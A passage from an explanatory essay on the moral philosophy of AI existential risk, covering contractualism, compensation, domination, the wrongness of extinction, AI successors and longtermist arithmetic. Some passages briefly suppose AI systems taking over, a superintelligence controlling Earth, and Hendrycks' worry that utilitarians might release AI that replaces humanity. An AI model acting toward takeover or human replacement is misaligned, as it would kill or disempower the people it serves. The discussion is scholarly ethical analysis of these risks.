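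This works best when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit. Under the Risky Policy, which buries nuclear waste, one group lives a little better and a different group dies centuries later. A guardian who represented only the later group would never agree.

Such a guardian could not know any of the people she represented, but she could reason from what Kumar calls their standpoint. Suppose again that the bad outcome of a launch is lock-in. If the launch succeeds, people born centuries later will have long, good lives whether it happens now or in 20 years. They lose nothing by waiting, and the risk of a locked-in world falls from 10% to 2%. Their guardian would therefore tell the developers to wait, while a guardian for the 80-year-old man would tell them to launch. Imagined consent can represent people who do not exist yet, but it does not resolve the conflict between them and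 the living.

Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who holds that people can reasonably reject a risk when others could have achieved a similar benefit more safely. If a developer could remove a danger with a month of testing, with little burden on anyone, it could not justify to the people exposed, whenever they live, a decision to skip the test. Cases are harder when extra safety takes decades.

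### The Faust parameter

If some risk is unavoidable, one might try to set a limit on it. Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02". With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

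Häggström declines to give his own limit but says it is far below the current risk, which he put in double-digit percentages in 2025. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't think this calculation alone proves that such a risk is forbidden, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. But he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

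Aaronson was describing a single bargain, not a limit for each new model. When each release carries a risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 51% after 35 releases and 87% after 100. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each release would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06%, about one in 1,700.

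The formula assumes that the risks are independent, so each release carries a 2% risk however many earlier ones we have survived. That may be false. The whole danger could come from one unknown fact, such as whether a training method used for every model has a fatal flaw that would appear at the first release. The total risk would then remain 2% however many releases followed. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was closer to this case, since the Trinity test largely settled the question for similar bombs. AI models, however, change from one release to the next. If they become more capable faster than they become safer, the risk of each release will rise and the total will be higher than the formula predicts.

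A Faust parameter is also only one person's limit. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but if the gamble fails, everyone else loses too, including people whose own limit is zero.

### Paying for the damage

Drivers usually carry insurance, and knowing that it will compensate victims makes the risk of driving easier to defend. Endörfer's main example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses his left arm when aircraft debris hits him in his field. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten injuries are foreseeable.

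Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. An airline could pay that sum to each victim, or it could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing after an injury. Beforehand, the two schemes have the same expected value for each person, and someone who cared only about expected value would prefer the advance payment if it were raised to a dollar. Ex ante contractualists therefore cannot explain why Jeb should get the $500,000. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already been compensated with 50 cents.

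Defenders of the ex ante view could say that people have a separate duty to help Jeb. Endörfer replies that if this duty requires restoring him fully, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its advantage of being less restrictive. If the duty covers only the trip to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. Most real people would also give up their claim to compensation in advance for some sum. They dislike gambling with their limbs, so they might refuse a dollar but accept perhaps $10,000, and whoever then lost an arm would still go without the rest of the compensation.

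Endörfer concludes that contractualists should judge risks ex post and permit many risky activities if victims are compensated. No payment can compensate someone for their own death, so he would prohibit a practice that will foreseeably kill people and brings others only lesser benefits. Such a practice can still be permissible if stopping it would lead to more deaths than it would prevent, as with ambulances.

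After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so any compensation would have to come beforehand, for instance as a share of an AI company's profits for everyone alive. Such a payment would resemble the 50 cents Endörfer objects to, and it would go only to people who already exist.

In a locked-in world there would be victims, but the people who imposed the risk might have died centuries earlier. A fund or a surviving institution could pay in their place. Deciding what would count as full compensation is harder. Endörfer uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, on which a payment fully compensates someone if it leaves her no worse off than she would otherwise have been. By that measure, a defender of the developers could claim that the developers owe nothing to a woman who exists only because of the launch and whose life is worth living. Compensation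 would need a different baseline, such as the treatment she was entitled to expect. Even then, money would be a poor substitute for the power to change the institutions she lives under. The developers could do more for her by ensuring in advance that later people could reverse the developers' actions.

### At the mercy of the decision

If a launch succeeds, there is no catastrophe to compensate anyone for, but some philosophers think that those who took the risk may still have wronged people by dominating them. In republican political theory, one person dominates another by holding unchecked power over her, whether or not he uses it badly. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with her. He still dominates her, since she lives well only because he lets her.

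Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply this idea to AI. They separate the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it, though one person can belong to more than one group. People who are exposed but have no say depend on the decision-makers, who may come to dominate them. Douglas and colleagues think decision-makers can prevent this by meeting their responsibilities to the people who depend on them. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) opens with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. They feared the trials were making their streets unsafe. On the domination view, the residents could have had a legitimate grievance even if the cars had never hit anyone.

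*Imposing Risks* adds exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. A company might do this if it chose a dangerous course partly because the people most exposed, such as future generations, could not sue, vote or protest.

People now alive can complain of domination however the launch turns out. The man of eighty may be delighted that the developers launched, and the woman of twenty may live for centuries because they did, but on the day of the launch the developers were risking both their lives and neither could stop them. The complaint is weaker for people born after a successful launch, because the danger had passed before they existed.

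The objection from domination is also harder to apply between generations. Earlier people always have power over later ones, so if that alone counted as domination, every generation would dominate the next and there would be no special objection to AI. But each generation can revise most of what the previous one decided. People born into a world with locked-in arrangements could not revise them, and would have this complaint even if they were treated well under them.

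## Whether extinction wrongs those it keeps from being born

A woman born into a locked-in world can object to what the developers did, but if AI kills everyone, the people who would have been born later never exist and so cannot object. The same is true in the launch-or-wait example, where launching now lowers the expected number of later people by 8 billion.

Many people nevertheless think this loss is the worst thing about extinction. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) quote the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". They ask whether contractualists must disregard the unborn.

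### What contractualists count

Finneron-Burns argued that they must in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent a vast number of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or early death.
- It would cause existing people psychological suffering, such as despair that nobody will come after them.

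She thinks contractualists can accept only the last two. The loss of civilisation counts only through its effects on individuals, and people who are never born do not count because, as she had argued before, someone who never exists has no interests and bears no burden.

On this account, developers who recklessly kill everyone wrong all eight billion people alive, but humanity's end adds little to the wrong. Suppose another disaster killed all but ten thousand people, whose descendants rebuilt civilisation. Almost every victim would have the same complaint in both cases, so Finneron-Burns would have to judge the two acts about equally wrong. Her view also means that the case for waiting must rest on the interests of living people, whose individual gains and losses favour launching at once.

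### The complaints of possible people

Beard and Kaczmarek reply with the case of a child whose life would be so bad that it would be better for her never to live. Most people think that creating her would wrong her. So a person can have a complaint about being created, depending on the kind of life she would have. They ask, in effect, why a good life should count for nothing.

One answer is that never existing has the same value as a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad, so every possible person who misses out on a good life is worse off. Beard and Kaczmarek recognise that this would paralyse contractualists because, as Finneron-Burns had warned, someone could then reject nearly every principle.

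Beard and Kaczmarek prefer Parfit's idea that existence can be good for a person without being *better* for her than never existing. On this view, people who fail to create her do not burden her, but they fail to benefit her. Beard and Kaczmarek would let contractualists consider her perspective in the outcome where she exists and is glad of it, and count her reasons against any principle that would have prevented her birth.

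The comparison with the miserable child is weakest here, because she has her complaint in the same world where she suffers. The happy child has nothing to complain of if she exists, and if she is never born, no one exists to have a complaint. Parfit discussed the view that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. He promised to return to it, but he submitted the paper unfinished on January 1, 2017, and died that night. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments could not force a contractualist to change her mind, and claim only that contractualism permits her to recognise the claims of possible people.

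Recognising the claims of the unborn would change less than one might expect. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that the claims of existing people could take priority, which would stop the unborn from vetoing everything. Contractualists also compare claims one at a time. In the launch-or-wait example, the chance that later people are born rises from 90% to 98% with waiting, so someone speaking for one of them could cite only that eight-point increase. The man of eighty has far more to lose, so his claim would prevail whether there were a thousand possible people or 100 billion.

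### The final value of humanity

Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view of risk, also denies that possible people have a claim to be born. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that extinction is wrong because humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He compares humanity to great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature, and points to the human capacities for language, moral reasoning, art, science and a sense of history.

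Frick thinks the proper response to such value is to cherish and protect the thing that has it, which does not commit people to wanting more of it. He can therefore say that humanity should last a long time without saying that there should be as many happy people as possible. He also thinks that if future lives were not worth living, the reason to preserve humanity would lapse or other reasons would outweigh it. Beard and Kaczmarek note that his view departs from Scanlon's ban on impersonal reasons. The duty to preserve humanity would be owed to nobody in particular, and Kumar worries that such duties give way too easily to the claims of the living.

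In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns questions whether Frick can separate humanity from the number of humans. Egypt can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Frick could accept this, since a forest can last without growing, but he would still have to say how many people are enough.

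Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, raises a more general objection. Fanciullo expects Frick to agree that an endless future in which every life is just barely not worth living would be worse than extinction. Fanciullo also presumes that if those lives were improved one at a time until all of them were just barely worth living, the future would be better than extinction, so the verdict changes at some point during the improvements.

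If only people's welfare matters, extinction becomes bad at the point where the good in future lives begins to outweigh the bad. If humanity also has value of its own, extinction should become bad at a lower level of welfare. If that extra value makes a difference only when good and bad exactly balance, it is worth less than a small improvement in one person's life. If it is worth more than that, Fanciullo thinks any dividing line is arbitrary. He concludes that welfare alone explains why extinction would be bad, though he admits that views like Frick's, which give humanity value of its own, are initially more attractive.

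His argument seems to prove too much. Someone who values both money and a friend's trust cannot name the exact sum for which she would betray the friend, but that doesn't mean the trust is worth nothing. Still, the objection shows that Frick has said little about how much weight humanity's value should carry, and anyone would need to know that before asking 1.24 billion people to die waiting for its sake.

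### Debts to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard proposed that extinction would wrong people who lived in the past. Many of those people made great sacrifices for later generations, beyond what duty required. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that if someone makes such a sacrifice because she reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, failing to promote that good wrongs her. Extinction would waste these sacrifices, and because the people who made them really lived, contractualists would not have to rely on complaints from the unborn.

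In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replies that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous. If a soldier died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom, and they and their own children did, he might already have achieved everything he died for, even if humanity ended now. She also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without support, that existence benefits people. If it doesn't, extinction doesn't deprive the unborn of anything the dead could have given them.

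Kaczmarek and Beard maintain that people can wrong the dead by squandering their sacrifices, even though this makes nothing worse for the dead. They can defend the assumption about existence with Parfit's distinction between what is good for a person and what is better for her. The ambiguity is harder to remove, because some people who made sacrifices were thinking of the distant future, but many were thinking of their grandchildren, some of whom are alive now and would die during a 20-year wait.

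### Counting the lost lives themselves

On an impersonal view, extinction can be bad even if it wrongs no one. Total utilitarians, for example, want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, so they count every life worth living as a gain, including the 8 billion expected lives that waiting adds.

The main problem with this view is that it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any large population of people with excellent lives, the existence of some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Suppose each of the 100 billion later people in the example has a life worth 100 units, for a total of 10 trillion. A future with 11 trillion people whose lives are worth one unit each has a higher total, but few people can believe that it is the better future. Parfit hoped that one of his later principles would help avoid the conclusion,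 but according to Beard and Kaczmarek, he did not think it could necessarily do so by itself.

Denying that good lives add value raises problems too. Frick holds that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. One of his arguments, taken from the philosopher John Broome, is that people who assess road safety measures count the lives saved but ignore the descendants those survivors will have. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that people ignore the descendants because they know so little about them. People do count the effects on the unborn when a policy aims to improve their lives, as genetic screening can.

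Neutrality about good lives has a troubling implication if it does not extend to bad ones. Any large future population will include some people whose lives are miserable. If their suffering counts against the future and everyone else's happiness does not count in its favor, adding that population makes things worse, however well most people live.

### A thousand years and no children

Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Nobody dies early or against their will, so the case separates the loss of future people from the killing that an AI catastrophe would involve.

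Finneron-Burns's account gives no clear reason to think it wrong for a generation to choose to be the last. Its members might grieve that nobody will follow them, but they accepted that when they chose. Parfit thinks the outcome would probably be very much worse than if humanity continued, because of what later people could achieve over millions or billions of years.

A total utilitarian could agree with him by counting years of life. Eight billion people who each live a thousand years live 8 trillion years in total. A steady population of eight billion with ordinary lifespans would live as many years in the same millennium, and would then continue. If every year is equally good, the outcome with one long-lived generation is worse because it lacks all the life that would come after the first thousand years.

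Frick can condemn the choice without this arithmetic, because it ends something of great value. Kaczmarek and Beard can say that it wastes the sacrifices of earlier people. Possible people might also object, if they have claims at all. But each living person gains more than nine hundred years of life, and contractualists who give existing people priority could hold that this gain outweighs the objections of possible people.

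Many people also think that nobody ever has a duty to have children. If they are right, each member of the last generation is permitted not to have children, even though together they end human history. Anyone who still thinks that they do something wrong needs a reason beyond the complaints of the living.

### Whether AI successors would be future generations

Human extinction might not leave the world empty, because the AI systems that replaced humanity could be conscious, do science, make art and live better than any human has. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that humanity's light "can go on without meat humans".

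Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include such successors. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life originating on Earth, and Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Finneron-Burns also describes Derek Shiller's more drastic argument that if artificial minds would live much better lives than humans, people should engineer human extinction to free resources for them.

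Finneron-Burns rejects these definitions. She agrees that human bodies are not enough, since a virus that permanently destroyed everyone's ability to reason would end humanity even if the species survived. But she thinks humanity must include human beings as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so a world of highly intelligent machines without humans would be no better than extinction. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she argues that it matters to us whether humans or machines carry on reason and culture, because people feel kinship with their own kind, even though it might make no difference to the cosmos.

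Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that whether humanity survives through very different successors depends on why human survival matters. People who want to conserve what exists will care how closely the successors resemble present humans in mind and body. Others may care mainly about the values that govern the future, and would accept very alien descendants if they became alien for the right reasons. On this second view, a gradual change that people endorsed at each stage could count as survival, while a takeover by machines with similar abilities would not.

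Frick's view leaves open whether AI successors would preserve humanity's value. They might have all the capacities that he thinks make humanity valuable. But he also says that much of what people mean by "humanity" would be lost if each human generation knew nothing of those before it. Successors that remembered human history and carried it on would presumably preserve more of humanity's value than successors that discarded that history.

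Many philosophers believe that any being capable of good or bad conscious experience matters morally, which would include digital minds with that capacity. Mogensen counts every being with moral status when he considers the value of the future. Under contractualism, we could also owe justification to digital minds that will be able to assess reasons, just as we do to people not yet born. In this sense, AI successors could belong to future generations even if they did not continue humanity. But these arguments would not justify killing eight billion people to make room for them.

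In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, charges that some people at AI companies might accept such a replacement, or at least risk it. He argues that if AI systems can turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than humans, total utilitarians must favour giving the resources to the systems. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% or so accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

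These figures are one researcher's estimates. Hendrycks bases his case about the people he names at Anthropic on marriages, a shared house and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He cites nothing they have said in favour of extinction, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse it. He worries that if the public voted to keep humans in control, utilitarians might regard that as a harmful lock-in and release AI systems that could take over, accepting some risk of extinction for the sake of a happier universe.

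People who think digital minds count can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that an AI system that kills its makers while pursuing goals nobody intended has no particular reason to create happy minds. Even if one failed launch in ten produced successors as numerous and happy as the people it kept from being born, waiting 20 years would cut the chance of a future with neither those people nor such successors from 9% to 1.8%. Someone who cares equally about human and digital welfare therefore has a strong reason to wait.

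Caring about digital minds does not require getting rid of humans either. Hendrycks criticises a compromise described by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which AI systems receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. He thinks it shows which of the two utilitarians would choose if they could not have both. But 0.01% of a galaxy of 100 billion stars would still be ten million stars.

The reply is weaker against Shiller's proposal, in which the successors are sure to flourish and human survival does use up resources they could have. A strict total utilitarian would then have to favour replacement if the gain was large enough. Contractualists would not, because every living person could object to being killed.

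Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This protects humans from being replaced by machines that are strangers to them. But people born centuries from now will also have only weak connections to anyone alive today, so a developer who followed Eigenism might give them little more weight than the machines.

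## Whether the number of future people settles the matter

Anyone who simply adds up expected lives will choose to wait in the launch-or-wait example, because waiting adds 8 billion future lives and loses only 580 million among people now alive. Longtermists think the real future could hold far more people than the example allows. If so, even a tiny risk of extinction might outweigh everything that people now alive could gain.

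Bostrom has estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion), even without space settlement or digital minds. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Bostrom's conclusion that reducing the risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use smaller figures. Curran (2025) reports in *Longtermism and aggregation* that they expect at least 100 trillion future people on a very conservative calculation and consider a quadrillion a more reasonable estimate.

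With 10¹⁶ future people, a 20-year wait that led to 1.24 billion deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about one in eight million. Even if the wait lasted until everyone now alive had died, a reduction of one in a million would justify it.

This reasoning treats the creation of good lives as a gain, which many contractualists deny. It also depends on three other premises. The first is that benefits to different people add together, so enough small benefits can outweigh any large one. The second is that people should judge an option by its expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. The third is that a life counts equally no matter when it is lived. Economists often discount future benefits by several percent a year, partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. At 3% a year, one death today would count as much as about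 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. Few philosophers think a person's date of birth could matter that much.

The second premise has a strange consequence called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but if he promises enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes Greaves and MacAskill's reply that people sensibly wear seat belts although driving 500 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. But drivers make many trips, and over half a million miles the risk builds up to about one in a thousand, whereas humanity can go extinct only once. Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, argues that longtermism still holds if people ignore very small probabilities, partly because existential risks are not small enough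 to ignore. Eight percentage points is certainly too large to ignore. The worry is more serious for a single donor or researcher, who may have only a tiny chance of making a difference.

### If the danger never ends

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) grants all these premises but still doubts the conclusion. Many people who want to prevent extinction also think it is likely. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that if the risk stays this high, reducing it now is worth much less than longtermists suppose.

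In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth four centuries of human life at a risk of 20% per century, and 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1%. Halving this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

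The launch-or-wait example avoids this problem by assuming that 100 billion people will follow any successful launch. If each century after the launch instead carried a 20% risk of extinction, cutting the launch risk from 10% to 2% would add about a third of a century to humanity's expected survival. If the later risk were 0.1% per century, the same cut would add about 80 centuries.

A longtermist could reply that later centuries will be better or more populous. Thorstad finds that this reply helps much less when the risk is high. Even if each century's value grew with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century.

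A better reply is that the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful before becoming wise, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calculates how much cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth if this is true, measured in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
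|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the longtermist needs the dangerous period to be short and the safety afterwards to be nearly complete. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would bring this about, or that settling other planets would help soon enough. Settling other planets might protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth could presumably overcome a colony on Mars.

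He sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. If a successful launch did this, the future after it could be very long, and the launch's success would matter enormously. But permanent rule by a single entity could also be a form of lock-in.

### Arthur and the hundred million

Unlike Thorstad, Curran does not let the longtermist add up benefits to different people. In one of her cases, an unconscious man lies on a railway line, and a bystander can stop the train, but doing so would make all its passengers late. The bystander should stop it however many passengers there are, because none of them would lose nearly as much as the man would. Contractualists take such cases to show that people should compare complaints one at a time.

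In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran applies this to small risks in a case she calls Chancy Treatment. A hundred million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and giving them all a cheap pill would remove the risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment is 99.999% certain to cure him. The doctors can afford the pills or the treatment, but not both. The pills would save 5,000 lives on average, while the treatment would save one.

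The ex ante view judges each person's complaint by their prospects before the outcome is known. Arthur will die without help, while each of the others faces only a one-in-20,000 chance of death. On this view, his complaint is stronger than any of theirs, so the doctors should treat him. The same would hold if 100 trillion others were at risk, because each would still face only a one-in-20,000 chance of death.

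The ex post view considers the harms that someone or other may end up suffering. It gives a different answer if each person's risk is separate, because about 5,000 people will then almost certainly die without the pill. Contractualists can let numbers decide between equally strong complaints, so the doctors should give the pill. But an AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone together, and a shared risk weakens complaints even ex post. If the hundred million will either all live or all die, each complaint of death is discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur's complaint again outweighs each of them.

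Curran gives an AI version in *Longtermism and aggregation*. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, or fund AI security research that halves a country's one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million inhabitants. The research saves 50 lives on average. But if he funds it, he cannot tell the ten patients that 50 other people would otherwise have died, because almost certainly nobody would have.

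Curran assumes here that future people have the same kinds of complaints as the living and that their number is fixed, so her conclusion doesn't depend on doubting that people not yet born can be wronged. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) also disputes Greaves and MacAskill's claim that longtermism is compatible with a wide range of moral theories.

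Some philosophers accept partial aggregation, which allows lesser claims to be added together against a greater one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. On this view, saving ten people from quadriplegia can outweigh saving one from death, but preventing any number of headaches cannot. To test whether small risks qualify, Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. Crossing has a tiny risk of killing him, but he would be wrong to stay where he is. She reasons that if Harry may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, a hundred million people may not put theirs ahead of Arthur's.

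Francis (2024) disagrees in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. He imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and protecting eight million New Yorkers from a one-in-10,000 chance that they will all be killed. He would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives on average. Each New Yorker could lose her life, and he thinks the low probability should reduce the weight of her claim without making it irrelevant.

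He argues in part that both standard views have unacceptable results. Suppose a lottery is certain to kill 800 New Yorkers chosen at random from eight million. On the ex ante view, rescuers should save one known Californian rather than those 800. The ex post view avoids this result, but it makes the strength of one person's claim depend on how many others are in danger. If Bill has a one-in-100-million chance of dying in a lottery, his claim counts for little when he alone has a ticket and for much more when he is one of 99 million ticket holders, although his own position is the same.

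Francis must still explain why tiny risks of death do not make almost every action impermissible. Curran warns that if people ignored probability when deciding which claims are relevant, no airline would be permitted to shorten its routes by flying over an island with one inhabitant, because a falling plane might kill that person. Francis agrees that imposing such tiny risks is often permissible, as when someone with a broken finger is driven to hospital despite the danger to pedestrians. He therefore needs small risks of death to count against a certain death without making much smaller claims irrelevant.

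### The volcano

Curran also raises an objection to her own argument. She imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the money could instead save Donald, a dying patient in a distant city. The case has the same structure as Chancy Treatment with a shared risk, so contractualists must save Donald. Yet most people think governments should protect cities from volcanoes, and Curran admits that the contractualist conclusion is "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite".

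Her first reply is that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention even if they cannot justify each project separately. Although one project like this will almost certainly save nobody, ten thousand of them, in different places with independent risks, would have a better than 99% chance of saving at least one city. On the ex post view, the people in that city would have complaints nearly as strong as those of the untreated patients.

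She sees two problems with this reply. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a complaint discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. Second, governments could add useless projects to a successful programme and claim the same justification for them. The reply would also rarely help with extinction, because if each measure changes the odds only slightly, a programme would need an impractical number of measures before it was likely to save anyone.

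Curran also replies that the probabilities are low for different reasons in the two cases. Evacuation plans work, and they seldom save lives only because eruptions are rare. Over a long enough period, an eruption becomes likely, and so does the benefit of having a plan. Efforts to improve the far future are unlikely to succeed mainly because people have so little control over it, and waiting longer does not change that. How closely AI safety measures resemble evacuation plans depends on how well they work, so tests that reliably caught dangerous systems would resemble them much more than research that might or might not help.

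### When the risk is 10%

Many people think the danger from AI is much greater than one in a million. Curran replies that what matters is how much an action reduces the risk. A donor who lowers a 10% risk of extinction to 9.9999% improves each person's chance of survival by only one in a million, the same as if the risk had been tiny to begin with.

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that contractualists should generally favour the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bednets, over efforts to prevent extinction. But it concedes that AI safety work would take priority if extinction were likely enough and the work made a large enough difference. It considers efforts that lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. A government or an international coalition that could delay superintelligence for 20 years might lower it by far more.

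Even so, a larger risk does not change the verdict in Arthur's case if contractualists never add complaints together. Suppose the hundred million people each face a 10% risk of death, which the pill would remove. Giving them the pill would save ten million lives on average. But each person's complaint is still about a tenth as strong as Arthur's, so the doctors would still have to treat Arthur.

The same reasoning leads to an even less believable result in the launch-or-wait example. Suppose waiting a single day would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. A patient in her last hours would lose a 90% chance of the long good life, while everyone else's chance of avoiding extinction would rise by only eight percentage points. Contractualists who compared only individual gains and losses would have to launch that day for her sake.

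Partial aggregation does better here. If crossing the road carried a 10% chance of death, many people would think Harry could stay where he was. So by Curran's own test, a 10% risk of death may be relevant to a certain death, and the claims of a hundred million people facing that risk could together outweigh Arthur's.

The number of future people could then matter, but so would how badly each of them fared. Suppose the bad outcome of a launch is lock-in, and the 100 billion people born later have ordinary complaints against it, as Curran assumes. An eight-percentage-point risk to each of them amounts to 8 billion full complaints, compared with the 1.24 billion people who would die during the wait. The later people's complaints would outweigh those deaths if being locked in were as bad for a person as dying early, but not if it were only a tenth as bad.

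### People harmed by AI today

Other critics think that longtermism has already taken too much attention away from people AI is harming now. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, point out that many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders, whose companies profit from AI. They worry that these companies' biases will pass into their systems, and cite research that discrimination is a particular danger when developers in rich countries build systems for poorer ones. They also fear that people will use the number of future people to justify sacrificing the rights of people who are poor today. They still want to take extinction seriously, alongside these problems.

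Contractualists can support part of this objection. Someone wrongly denied medical care by a biased system has a nearly certain complaint, and a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would not outweigh it. But a 10% risk of death could easily outweigh a smaller present harm, such as being refused a loan. Jecker and colleagues also thought that forecasts of AI catastrophe could not draw on empirical evidence. Evaluators such as METR now have much more capable systems to study, though their findings leave much uncertain.

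The objection is strongest when preventing extinction and reducing present harms compete for the same money or attention. A company that declines to release a dangerous system takes neither from a bednet charity. It may give up profits, and some people may lose benefits the system would have brought, but it is refraining from endangering others rather than choosing whom to help.

### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

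In Curran's cases, people must decide whom to protect from a danger they did not create, whereas developers who launch a dangerous AI system create the danger themselves.

Suppose a company could release a system that would make everyone somewhat richer but had a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Nobody's life depends on the release. A twenty-year-old woman who could otherwise expect to live another sixty years would lose six of them on average. The strongest complaint against withholding the system would come from someone who missed out on the extra income. The woman's complaint is much stronger, whether contractualists judge it ex ante or ex post, so releasing the system would be wrong. Contractualists can reach this verdict without adding up complaints or counting anyone not yet born.

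The verdict is less clear if the launch would also save lives. Rethink Priorities suggests that helping one person is harder to justify when it harms others than when it merely leaves them without help. In a modified version of Chancy Treatment, the hundred million people are perfectly safe, but making Arthur's medicine would expose them all to a 10% chance of dying together. Hardly anyone would think it permissible for the doctors to make the medicine. Yet Arthur would gain almost his whole life, and each of the others would lose only a 10% chance of theirs, so a simple comparison of gains and losses would favour Arthur.

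To forbid the medicine, contractualists must argue either that causing death is worse than allowing it or that people can object to being gambled with at all. Both replies also supported the woman of twenty. They alone would not settle the case of the man of eighty, because nearly everyone the launch endangers could also gain a much longer life from it, whereas the hundred million would gain nothing from Arthur's medicine.

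## What present people stand to gain or lose

People now alive have most to gain from superintelligence if it lets them live much longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out how much risk this would justify. Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, deliberately leaving out future generations and postponing the impersonal analysis. In the forum version, he admits that he may never write that analysis, and warns that it would be needed to find the best date all things considered.

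### Surgery or Russian roulette

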